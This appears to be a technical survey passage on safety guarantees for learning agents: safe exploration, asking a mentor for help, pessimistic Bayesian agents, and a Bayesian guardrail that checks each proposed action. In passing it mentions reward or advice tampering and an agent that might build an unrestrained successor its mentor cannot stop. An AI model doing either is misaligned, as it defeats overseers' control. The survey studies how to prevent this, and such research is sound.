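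The guarantee is weaker than infinite-horizon safety because the rover makes a new plan after every step and the level applies to each plan separately. A hundred plans that each used their full allowance could leave only about a 13% chance of return (0.98¹⁰⁰). The method also needs good information about places the rover hasn't visited. Here the rover knew how slopes affect its movement, had a rough map from orbit and could measure heights from a distance.

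### Extending a safe region step by step

Suppose a robot explores a frozen lake where the ice must be at least 10 centimetres thick to carry it. It knows that the thickness changes by at most 2 centimetres per metre. If it drills where it stands and finds at least 16 centimetres of ice, all the ice within 3 metres is safe. It can then drive to the edge of this area, drill again and extend the safe region without driving onto ice that is too thin.

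SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, works in this way. It starts from a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe. Its measurements are noisy, so it uses the lower end of a confidence interval. It classifies a new state s as safe if, for some state s′ in its present safe region,

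lower bound at s′ − L × distance from s to s′ ≥ threshold

where L is the fastest rate at which safety can change. The agent may enter s only if it can also reach s from the safe region and return by a path of safe states. Among the states whose measurement might extend the region, it visits the one it is least certain about.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits is safe. The agent also finds the whole safely reachable region, up to a chosen accuracy, after finitely many measurements. The safety guarantee covers an infinite horizon from the first step, even though the agent doesn't initially know which states are dangerous. The risk doesn't accumulate because the confidence intervals hold jointly for all measurements, and the agent can stay in the region it has found once it finishes exploring.

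The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The agent must know exactly where each action leads, with no randomness, so that only the safety of each place is unknown. The guarantee would fail if a warm spring under the ice made its thickness drop by more than 2 centimetres per metre. Turchetta and colleagues state that the task is impossible without prior knowledge about safety, for instance if safety can change abruptly. The robot may also have to leave good ice unexplored because a strip of thin ice surrounds it.

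A simulated rover explored 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain that contained a steep hill and a crater with no way out. With SafeMDP, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without taking an unsafe action. A version that did not check for a way back got stuck, and a version that ignored steepness eventually attempted an unsafe slope.

The experiment used intervals of 1.4 standard deviations on each side, intended to make each iteration safe by itself. It did not use the theorem's intervals because guaranteeing safety for all steps together makes the agent very conservative. For δ = 0.05, the theorem's formula would have required more than a thousand standard deviations by the end of the run. A Gaussian quantity falls more than 1.4 standard deviations below its mean about 8% of the time. To compensate somewhat, the rover treated slopes above 25 degrees as unsafe, although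 it could climb slopes of 30 degrees.

### Learning from damage the agent survives

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) accepts some harm but limits how much the agent needs in order to identify unsafe actions. In the simplest setting, an agent faces several machines, some of which cause damage with an unknown probability. The agent keeps trying all of them and discards each one that causes damage the first time this happens. It never discards a safe machine, and it finds every unsafe one in finite expected time.

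They call the number of times the agent uses an unsafe machine its *exposure*. A machine that does damage with probability μ per use lasts 1/μ uses on average. With three unsafe machines whose probabilities are 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, the expected exposure is at most 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110, even in an endless run. Each machine does damage only once, but the agent can't tell when it has found them all unless it knows a lower limit on μ, for the same reason that other learners need p_min.

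If the designer tolerates machines with a low rate of damage, a single incident isn't enough reason to discard one. The agent instead discards a machine when its record fits an unacceptable rate much better than an acceptable one. The agent needs up to about 146 uses of each unsafe machine, on average, to distinguish a rate above 10% from one of 5% or less with at most a 5% chance of discarding an acceptable machine. The test is inconclusive for rates between 5% and 10%.

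In an MDP, damage may follow several steps after the action that made it unavoidable. The learner therefore carries out the elimination described earlier on observed transitions instead of a known model. If damage takes at most ℓ steps to appear, n is the number of state–action pairs and every possible transition has probability at least ρ, the expected number of samples is at most

(ℓ + 1) × (n/ρ) × ln(n + 1)

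For 200 pairs, ℓ = 5 and ρ = 0.1, that is about 64,000. The theorem assumes the learner can sample any state and action at will, as in a simulator.

Castellano and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot that had to avoid walls and an obstacle. It learned which actions were unsafe over two million episodes, each ending if the robot hit something. When the robot then learned to drive to a target, it succeeded in all 100 test runs at each stage of training, while a standard learner still failed in about half of them after 50,000 episodes.

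The method suits minor damage, such as a scraped bumper, but not fatal damage, such as a fall down the stairs. As long as an unsafe machine remains, the agent keeps returning to it until it does damage, so the agent suffers at least one incident with probability one. If that incident is fatal, the method guarantees the agent's destruction. A company with a hundred robots that share their records could lose three to three fatal machines and protect the rest, but a single rover on Mars has no other robots to learn from.

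## How much safety does asking a mentor for help buy?

A *mentor* is a person or trusted policy that an agent can ask what to do. If the mentor is always safe and follows a simple enough rule, and if similar situations call for similar actions, the agent can keep its total risk small over an endless run while asking about an ever smaller share of its decisions. But this guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it provides no assurance of safety over an endless run if the mentor has even a small constant risk at each step.

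A mentor can tell an agent what it could otherwise learn only by failing. In the building with two bays, a robot may need three billion test steps to see the bad floor collapse, but a mentor who knows the building can say which floor is sound in one answer.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that meets a situation x at each step, described by n numbers. It either picks an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the action the mentor names. The *payoff* μₜ(x, a) of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. It equals one minus the per-step risk, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run. The regret over T steps is

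R_T = Π μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Π μₜ(xₜ, agent's action)

If the mentor's actions give a 99% chance of surviving the run and the agent's give 97%, the regret is 0.02.

The aim is *subconstant* regret, meaning that this total shrinks to zero as the planned length T grows. Ordinary learning theory adds the payoffs and requires only sublinear regret. An agent with a regret of √T meets that requirement but loses 1,000 units in a million steps, which is 1,000 crashes if each unit is a crash.

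The agent never observes the payoffs. A robot, for example, can tell whether it has fallen but not how likely the fall was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, and the share of steps on which it asks for help must also shrink to zero.

To use an answer more than once, the agent needs a link between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: for some number L and any two situations x and x′,

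| μₜ(x, mentor's action at x) − μₜ(x, mentor's action at x′) | ≤ L × distance from x to x′

Suppose x is the wetness of the landing, from 0 to 1, and L = 1. If the mentor crosses at a wetness of 0.30, crossing at 0.31 is at most one percentage point riskier than whatever the mentor would do there.

### Why occasional questions can fail

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret tends to 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly doesn't survive, although the mentor certainly would. This holds even if the agent knows L and every future situation in advance.

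The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into f equal sections and draws the situations uniformly from it. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action carries no risk at the section's edges, but its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the perfectly safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The mentor's answer in one section therefore provides no information about the others.

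If the agent asks at most g questions, the proof sets the number of sections, f, to about √(gT), which is far more than g but far less than T. The agent therefore never asks about most sections. There it can only guess, and on average it is wrong half the time. A wrong action carries an average risk of L/(4f), so the total risk over the run is about LT/(8f). This total grows without limit because f grows more slowly than T.

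For example, if L = 1 and the agent asks a million questions in a trillion steps, there are a billion sections and the risks add up to about 125, so the chance of survival is at most about e⁻¹²⁵. More sections would not make the problem harder. With f = T, each mistake carries a risk of at most L/(2T), so even an agent that is always wrong survives with a probability of about 61%.

### A mentor with a simple rule

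In this construction, the mentor's rule switches back and forth more and more often as the run gets longer. A simpler rule makes the problem solvable. Suppose the mentor crosses the landing below some level of wetness and takes the corridor above it. The rule then has two *segments*, ranges in which the mentor's action stays the same. For rules with at most K segments, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that is easy to follow:

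1. Divide the range into buckets of width 1/g, where g depends on T.
2. Ask the mentor the first time a situation falls in a bucket, and repeat that answer for later situations in the same bucket.
3. When a bucket has been in use for T/g steps, split it in half. Ask again in any half that contains no earlier question.

The agent can make mistakes only in a bucket where the mentor's action changes. Each mistake there costs at most L/g, and the bucket splits after T/g steps. Its halves are half as wide, so later mistakes cost at most half as much. The total for each change in the mentor's rule is therefore at most

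(T/g) × (L/g) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2LT/g²

The theorem states the bound as 2LKT/g², with at most 5g questions when the situations lie between 0 and 1. If K = 2, L = 1 and g = T^(2/3), it gives:

| Planned steps | Extra chance of catastrophe, at most | Questions, at most | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4% | 50,000 | 5% |
| 1 billion | 0.4% | 5 million | 0.5% |
| 1 trillion | 0.04% | 500 million | 0.05% |

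A longer run is safer in total because an agent that plans for it uses narrower buckets from the start. These bounds hold for any sequence of situations, even one that an opponent picks while watching the agent.

### More complicated situations

For situations described by several numbers, Plaut and colleagues assume the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too rich. They measure richness in two ways. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of situations for which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. For rules of the form "cross if the wetness is below some level", it is 1, because no such rule crosses at the wetter of two wetness levels but not at the drier one. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes the worst sequence of situations can force on the best learner. It is infinite for the same rules, since an opponent can keep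 choosing the middle of the range where the learner is still unsure.

A finite Littlestone dimension is enough for any sequence of situations. If only the VC dimension is finite, chance must play some part in choosing the situations, and no small region may be too likely. The algorithm starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the class, and gives each policy the same weight. A small number ε sets how cautious it is. At each step:

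1. With probability 1/√(εT), the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise it draws a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and considers the action which that policy recommends.
3. It looks for a recorded situation within a distance of ε^(1/n) in which the mentor chose that same action. If there is none, the present situation counts as unfamiliar, so the agent asks and records the answer.
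4. If there is one, the agent takes the action.

The weights limit the number of mistakes to about Tε, and the check for familiarity limits the regret from each to Lε^(1/n). In one dimension the algorithm uses ε = T^(−2/3). Up to constants and logarithms, the agent then makes T^(1/3) mistakes that each add T^(−2/3) to the regret, for a total of T^(−1/3). In a million steps, it makes about 100 mistakes that each add a risk of one in 10,000, or 1% altogether. The agent asks on the order of T^(5/6) questions, which is 100,000 in a million steps. Most of them are the random questions in the first step of the algorithm.

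In n dimensions the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps with a question is of order T^(−1/(4n+2)). For a run of a trillion steps, again without constants and logarithms, these are:

| Numbers that describe a situation | Extra chance of catastrophe | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 5 | 8% | 28% |
| 10 | 27% | 52% |

The logarithm of a trillion is about 28, and the bound for five dimensions already exceeds 100% when the logarithm is included. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the theorem is useful only if a few numbers capture everything that matters for safety.

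### From a planned length to an endless run

Each of these bounds covers a run whose length the agent knows in advance, so none of them guarantees infinite-horizon safety. Suppose a robot plans for a million steps, then continues past them using the answers it already has. It may apply one answer throughout a bucket in which the mentor's rule changes. If the wetness is repeatedly in the part of the bucket where that answer is wrong, the robot takes a small risk each time and is certain to fall eventually.

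In their 2025 paper on irreversible environments, Plaut and colleagues mention that standard *doubling tricks* remove the need to know T. The agent plans for T₀ steps, then starts afresh with a plan for 2T₀ steps, then 4T₀, and so on. Their theorems don't state a total for the endless run, but we can derive one. The algorithms also have bounds on *additive* regret, the sum of the extra risks at all steps. The chance of surviving falls by at most this sum, so the bounds for successive phases can simply be added. For the bucket algorithm in the table, where the bound for a phase of T steps is 4T^(−1/3), the total is at most

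4T₀^(−1/3) × (1 + 2^(−1/3) + 2^(−2/3) + …) ≈ 19.4 × T₀^(−1/3)

The series converges, and with a first phase of a billion steps, its total is 1.9%. If the mentor never fails, the agent therefore has at least a 98% chance of never failing, which is infinite-horizon safety with δ = 0.02. Making each phase eight times as long as the last lowers the total to 0.8%, because the bounds then halve from phase to phase (0.4%, 0.2%, 0.1% and so on).

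This agrees with the earlier condition that the per-step risks must have a finite sum. A phase of T steps adds a risk of order T^(−1/3), which is T^(−4/3) per step on average. The risk falls this fast only because the agent never stops asking for help, although the share of steps on which it asks shrinks to zero. The series also converges in higher dimensions, but more slowly. In ten dimensions the total is about 31 times the bound for the first phase, and that bound is itself hard to make small.

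### When the agent's actions change what comes next

Regret as defined so far compares the agent with the mentor in the situations that the *agent* meets. Suppose a car speeds towards a wall and asks for help only when it is too late to brake. The mentor couldn't avoid the crash from there either, so the crash adds no regret. The earlier acceleration also adds none, because it caused no crash at the time.

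The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues closes this gap by comparing two runs from the same starting state, one by the agent and one by the mentor. The environment is an MDP that may have irreversible actions and infinitely many states, and the agent never gets a reset. Local generalization now applies to the transition probabilities. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar state, the next state must have nearly the same distribution as it would under the mentor's action in the current state. The agent must also earn reward, and regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's.

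Both this regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. In one dimension that is T^(3/4), or about a billion for a trillion steps. Earlier regret guarantees for agents with a mentor in such environments applied only when there were finitely many states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every state.

The proof builds on the catastrophe model. Since the agent never observes the payoffs, its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore choose payoffs that measure how far the agent's transitions depart from the mentor's. With this choice, the chance of being in a given set of states at any step differs between the agent's run and the mentor's by at most some R, of order T^(−1/4) in one dimension. The agent then loses at most about R in reward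 per step, which adds up to order T^(3/4) over T steps.

For safety, R matters more than the bound on reward. An agent can't leave a trap, so if it is outside one at step T, it has never been in it. The agent's chance of falling into the trap during the run therefore exceeds the mentor's by at most R. The bound on reward alone would be much weaker, because a regret of a billion in a trillion steps would allow an agent to destroy itself with certainty a billion steps before the end.

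### Delegating with a finite list of hypotheses

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a regret bound for environments with traps by letting the agent hand some decisions to an advisor. The agent has a list of N hypotheses, each of which specifies both the dynamics and how the advisor behaves. Under every hypothesis, the advisor must be *sane*. A sane advisor never takes an action that loses value in the long run, and it takes a long-run optimal action with a probability above some ε. The method works as follows:

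1. At the start of each stretch of time, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its present beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under *every* remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. If not, the agent delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after seeing the next state and any action by the advisor, and it strikes off every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

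If the agent faces two doors and one is a trap, it can learn which is safe by delegating once to the advisor and seeing which door the advisor walks through.

Kosoy measures regret in discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The bound on regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations to the mentor is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If γ is so close to 1 that the agent looks about a trillion steps ahead, these are 0.001 and 1,000, each multiplied by a constant that can be large. The regret bound also grows at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With a thousand hypotheses, the bound is above the maximum possible regret of 1 unless the agent looks more than 10¹⁸ steps ahead.

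A limit on discounted regret, like one on discounted cost, is a weak guarantee for an endless run. The agent's settings also depend on γ, so it can't just look further ahead as it goes. But the check in the second step gives a stronger guarantee than the regret bound. The agent can take an action that loses long-run value only if it has ruled out the true hypothesis. The inverse of that hypothesis's probability is a supermartingale that starts at N, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/η is at most ηN. With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, the agent has at least a 99% chance of never taking such an action on its own. Kosoy doesn't present this as a separate theorem, but ηN is one of the terms in the regret bound.

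The limit on delegations also holds over an endless run, so with high probability the agent eventually stops asking for help. This is possible because its list of hypotheses is finite. The agent delegates when some hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the planned action, and if the advisor then takes that action, this refutes the hypothesis.

Kosoy's agent can also end up doing better than its advisor, who only has to choose an optimal action now and then. If every action is safe, an advisor who acts at random is good enough. The agent of Plaut and colleagues only learns to imitate its mentor, but all it needs is a class of policies, which may be infinite, that includes the mentor's. Kosoy's agent needs a list of hypotheses that includes the true environment, so its guarantee no longer applies if the environment has a second stairwell that every hypothesis leaves out.

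*New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two further results. Under certain assumptions, the method also prevents anyone, including the advisor, from tampering with the agent's reward or the advice it receives. In another variant, the agent can stop catastrophes that the advisor could not stop alone. This result needs weaker conditions on the advisor, because an advisor facing a catastrophe it can't stop will lose long-run value whatever it does.

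### What the mentor has to get right

A mentor whose risk is one in a million per step has a 37% chance of surviving a million steps. An agent with a regret of 0.04 relative to that mentor has at least a 33% chance. The mentor's chance of surviving an endless run is zero, so even an agent that fails at the first step has no regret. Plaut and colleagues accept this and argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

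The theorems assume that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation. But even a good mentor may give a wrong answer once when tired, and the agent then repeats it. In a run of a trillion steps, the bucket algorithm can use one answer 10,000 times before it splits the bucket, and even after the split, the half containing the question keeps that answer. The agent could ask several times and take the majority answer, but this would need more questions and a new proof.

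A mentor who knows one safe action doesn't have to recognise every danger, as Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out about their own method in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, though their guarantee also fails if a mentor causes the disaster. In the office building, a porter who always sends the robot by the corridor doesn't need to know how slippery the landing is. But the agent asks for help precisely when a situation is unfamiliar, and it may be just as unfamiliar to the mentor. Kosoy's condition is especially demanding in such situations, because the advisor must avoid every trap, including those whose effects appear only years later.

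The mentor must also be available. At ten decisions a second, a billion steps take a little over three years. Five million questions in that time means one every 20 seconds on average, day and night, and more often at the beginning. A company with a thousand such robots would need many mentors unless the robots share the answers they get.

### Situations that only look alike

Local generalization fails if a small change in the situation makes a familiar action fatal. Plaut and colleagues show that without local generalization, an agent that asks on an ever smaller share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor's rule is very simple. Suppose the mentor takes one action in a short interval of situations and another action everywhere else, and any mistake is fatal. If the agent asks a million questions in a trillion steps, the interval can be as short as a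 billionth of the range of situations. The agent then has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of asking a question inside the interval. About a thousand of the situations it encounters will fall there, so it will almost certainly make a fatal mistake. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether another assumption could replace local generalization, and suggest Bayesian inference as a possibility.

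The safety gained by asking a mentor depends heavily on how the agent describes its situation. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 millimetres wide and the other 3.1, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a description that records only the size violates local generalization, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the description or the value of L, but it must be able to measure how far a situation is from those it has asked about. In practice this requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which the paper calls a major open problem. If the detector missed one unfamiliar danger in a thousand, the agent would face that danger without help.

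### Abstaining when nobody can help

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. At each step it can follow this policy or abstain, which gives a reward of 0. The reward for following the policy is at most 1 but has no lower limit, and it changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

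The algorithm abstains whenever a situation is further than ln T from the most familiar one. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cubes and follows the policy in each cube until the results show that it does harm there. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the regret is sublinear. In one dimension it is of order T^(2/3), plus a term for the reward that the agent misses by abstaining beyond ln T. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret, because the agent can't learn safely whether its policy works there.

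This agent still learns from its own mistakes. With L = 1 and a planned run of a trillion steps, one mistake inside the trusted region can reduce its reward by about 28 units. That loss is trivial compared with the reward from a trillion steps, provided the agent survives to earn it. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable once T is large enough, and they suggest studying traps instead. When a mistake could end the run, their agent's only safe choice in an untested situation is to abstain, and it then never learns what would have happened if it had acted.

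## Can a cautious Bayesian agent stay safe for its whole life?

A Bayesian agent that plans for the worst of the worlds it finds plausible can run forever and, with probability close to one, never be the first to cause a given disaster, even if nobody has described that disaster to it. The original version of this result assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The agent's mentor may still cause the disaster in every version.

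### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that has a countable list of *world-models*. Each model gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history. The models don't have to be MDPs, so the rules may change over time and the same situation may never return. The agent gives each model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

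1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the likeliest ones until their total weight exceeds β, for example 0.95.
2. For every policy, it finds the lowest value, or discounted average reward, that any of these models predicts. It plans to follow the policy whose lowest value is highest.
3. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates what acting like that mentor would be worth in that world. If this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor choose the action.
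4. It also defers to the mentor if its worst-case value is 0 whatever it does.

Suppose a robot can take a new ramp or a familiar corridor. It has three models, with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The ramp's value is 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under these models, and the corridor's value is 0.6 under all three. An ordinary Bayesian agent takes the ramp, because the ramp's average value is 0.79. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 also takes the ramp, because it ignores the third model. With β = 0.95 the agent keeps all three models, so the ramp's worst-case value is 0 and the agent prefers the corridor.

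Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some positive amount, so the agent can imagine a reward of 0 but never receives one. They prove that the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's in the limit, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero.

### A model in which disaster follows

Let E be an event that the agent's latest action completes, such as driving onto the landing for the first time. The designer doesn't need to know or describe E. But the list must contain models that can detect it, so a program must be able to check for E within certain limits on time and memory.

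Let μ be the true environment. The proof uses a second model, μ_E, which is identical to μ until E happens, after which the reward is always 0.

1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. The ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ).
2. The models that the agent leaves out have a total weight below 1 − β. As long as μ_E weighs more than that, the agent must keep it.
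3. While the agent keeps μ_E, any action that completes E has a worst-case value of 0. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent defers to the mentor. Either way, the agent doesn't cause E.

The agent can therefore cause E only if the weight of the true model at some point falls to (1 − β)/c_E or below.

### One bound for the whole run

Misleading observations can lower the weight of the true model. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent starts by giving equal weight to the coin being fair and to it having two heads. If the first toss is heads, the weight of the true model falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and if it is tails, the weight rises to 1. The inverse of the weight goes from 2 to either 3 or 1, so on average it stays at 2.

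The same is true in general. Let w be the present weight of the true model, μ(o) the probability it gives to the next observation o, and ξ(o) the weighted average of the probabilities that all the models give to o. By Bayes' rule, the new weight is wμ(o)/ξ(o). Averaged over the observations that can really occur, its inverse is

Σ μ(o) × ξ(o) / (wμ(o)) = Σ ξ(o) / w ≤ 1/w

The inverse is therefore a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it *ever* grows by a factor of c is at most 1/c. If we choose c so that w(μ)/c equals (1 − β)/c_E, this gives

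P( the agent is ever the first to cause E ) ≤ (1 − β) / ( c_E × w(μ) )

If the mentor never causes E, this is infinite-horizon safety, with the right-hand side as δ. The agent can fail only if its observations are extremely misleading at some point, so the proof doesn't add up the risks from each step.

### How much pessimism the bound requires

Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and c_E is 0.001. To keep the chance of failure at 1%, the designer needs

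1 − β = 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

The agent may then ignore only one ten-millionth of its belief. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program, c_E = 0.001 corresponds to an event that takes about ten bits to describe. For an event that takes 30 bits, the share of belief the agent ignores, 1 − β, must be about one in ten trillion.

The designer usually knows neither w(μ) nor c_E, so they can't use the formula to choose β. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for the first N steps and treating the resulting weights as the new prior. If this raised the weight of the true model from 0.01 to 0.9, the agent could ignore 90 times as much of its belief.

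The theorem concerns one event at a time, but its proof covers many at once. If the weight of the true model stays above (1 − β)/0.001, the agent doesn't cause *any* event for which c_E is at least 0.001. With w(μ) = 0.01, there can be at most about 100,000 such events, because each has a model with a weight of at least 0.00001 and the weights add up to 1. No β below 1 covers every event, because more complicated events have ever smaller values of c_E.

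### What the theorem leaves out

The true environment must be on the list, since otherwise it has no weight and the martingale argument doesn't apply. Cohen and Hutter can make this a mild assumption by listing every environment that a program can simulate, but the agent then can't calculate its weights in practice. Even with a short list, planning is slow because their approximate algorithm goes through every possible history up to its planning horizon. With two actions, two observations, two rewards, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerated error of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps, which gives about 5 × 10³⁹ histories.

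The theorem also protects only against events that have never happened. Once the mentor has driven the robot across the landing and the robot has received a positive reward, the evidence refutes μ_E. From then on, the robot may cross whenever crossing looks worthwhile.

A less obvious limit is that E depends on the history and the latest action but not on what the environment does next. Whether a robot falls down the stairs, for example, depends on whether it slips after it acts. Once the fall is part of the history, every possible next action completes the event "has fallen", so the agent defers to the mentor and the theorem is satisfied, even though the robot has already fallen. The theorem can cover the event "takes an action that could lead to a fall" if a program can check for it, but then the mentor must never take such an action either.

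The mentor may also cause an event that it would almost never cause alone. In an example from the same paper, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of ½. The agent learns to prefer heads, and Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β, its long-run share of heads stays above one half with probability one. An observer is then certain to become 99% sure at some point that the choices favour heads, which would have only a small chance of ever happening under the mentor alone.

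This doesn't contradict the safety theorem. If β is close enough to 1, the agent very probably doesn't make the choice that finally convinces the observer, so the mentor must make it. The agent's earlier choices have brought the observer so close to certainty that one ordinary toss by the mentor is enough. Here the agent's departure from the mentor is harmless and earns more reward. But even if the mentor would avoid E alone, a designer can't infer that the agent and mentor together will avoid it. Ebtekar and Cohen likewise point out that a mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions, and they leave open how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event.

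### Something to lose

Their own agent changes the scale of rewards instead of searching for the worst model. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a reward of −L possible, where L is large. After long experience of good rewards, it could gain little by trying anything new and could lose a great deal. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 1,999, a one-in-a-thousand probability that every future reward will be −L is enough to bring in the mentor.

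For any event E, the agent's prior includes a model that copies *the agent's whole mixture of models* until E happens and pays −L forever afterwards. This model has predicted the past exactly as well as the mixture, so its share of the agent's belief can't shrink before E happens. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that checks for E. The share is then at least about 2^(−K(E)), and there is a constant C such that if

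L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the agent never causes E before a mentor does. This bound has no δ and doesn't depend on the weight of the true environment, because the proof compares the model of disaster with the mixture instead of with the truth.

It also gives some protection after the first occurrence. The agent can cause the nth occurrence of E only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds L/2^(K(E) + C). If L is a thousand times the minimum, mentors must have caused the first 36 occurrences before the agent can cause one.

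Over the entire run, the agent hands over to a mentor for safety on an expected total of at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ)) steps. For L = 1,024, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.01, that is about 470,000 steps. The agent also follows the mentor at random times to explore. By the paper's formula, exploration takes up at most about 7% of the first trillion steps when γ = 0.99, and its share shrinks to zero as the run continues. The total number of mentor steps still grows without limit, so a mentor with any constant risk of causing E per step is certain to cause it eventually.

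This exploration lets the agent perform nearly as well as its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, whereas Cohen and Hutter proved no rate. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no program can compute their agent exactly. The agent also avoids new things that would be good, including any achievement beyond its mentors. And it might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor who takes over may be unable to stop.

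### Copying a mentor cautiously

An agent that only has to imitate its mentor doesn't need a model of the world. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) give the agent a countable list of possible mentor policies, each with a weight. The agent keeps every policy whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that policy and all likelier ones. Its probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any of the kept policies assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the mentor to act.

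In the paper's test, the mentor recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The agent started with about half a million possible policies. At one point, the plausible policies gave one recommendation probabilities between 11% and 44%, so the agent made it with probability 11%. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left, and the agent asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or on about 4% of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation.

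By the same martingale argument, the mentor's true policy stays among the plausible ones at all times with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is that policy's prior weight. As long as it stays plausible, the agent is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the mentor would be. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, there is at least a 99% chance that the agent never takes an action that the mentor has no chance of taking, even in an endless run.

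The guarantee is much weaker for disasters that the mentor has a small but nonzero chance of causing. If the agent asks for help with probability θ at some step, the chance that the mentor takes a given action adds to the chance that the agent takes it, so the action's total probability can be up to 1 + θ times its probability under the mentor alone. These factors multiply over the run. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of θ³ over all steps has a finite expected value, but the sum of θ may still be infinite, so the product may grow without limit.

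Their theorem about such disasters therefore gives a finite-window guarantee. It applies to a fixed number of steps t, and the bound generally gets worse as t grows. The bound is also loose. With two actions and the values of w and α above, it is below 1 for even a single step only if the mentor's own chance of causing the disaster is below about e^(−169,000). The result matters mainly because it needs no resets and almost no assumptions about the environment, only that the environment responds to an action in the same way whether the agent or the mentor chose it.

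### A guardrail that checks each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this mathematics to check the actions of a separate agent. Its *guardrail* has a list of theories, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail rejects the action if a sufficiently cautious prediction of that probability exceeds a threshold C.

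If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually has the largest weight with probability one. From then on, the guardrail can use whichever theory has the highest product of weight and predicted harm. That theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one, because its product is at least as high and its weight is no greater. However, the proposition doesn't specify how long the true theory takes to gain the largest weight, and it gives no protection before then.

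An agent's actions influence what it observes next, so its data are usually not independent. For this case Bengio and colleagues use the same set of plausible theories as the imitator. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any plausible theory

at every step and for every proposed action. With a prior weight of 0.01 and δ = 1%, α must be below 0.0001.

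The underlying bound on how far the true theory's weight can fall is nearly the best possible. Suppose a rival theory is certain that the first observation will be a 1, while the true theory gives this a small probability δ, and the two make identical predictions from then on. If a 1 appears, the true theory loses nearly all of its weight relative to the rival, and no later observation can restore it because both theories predict it equally well.

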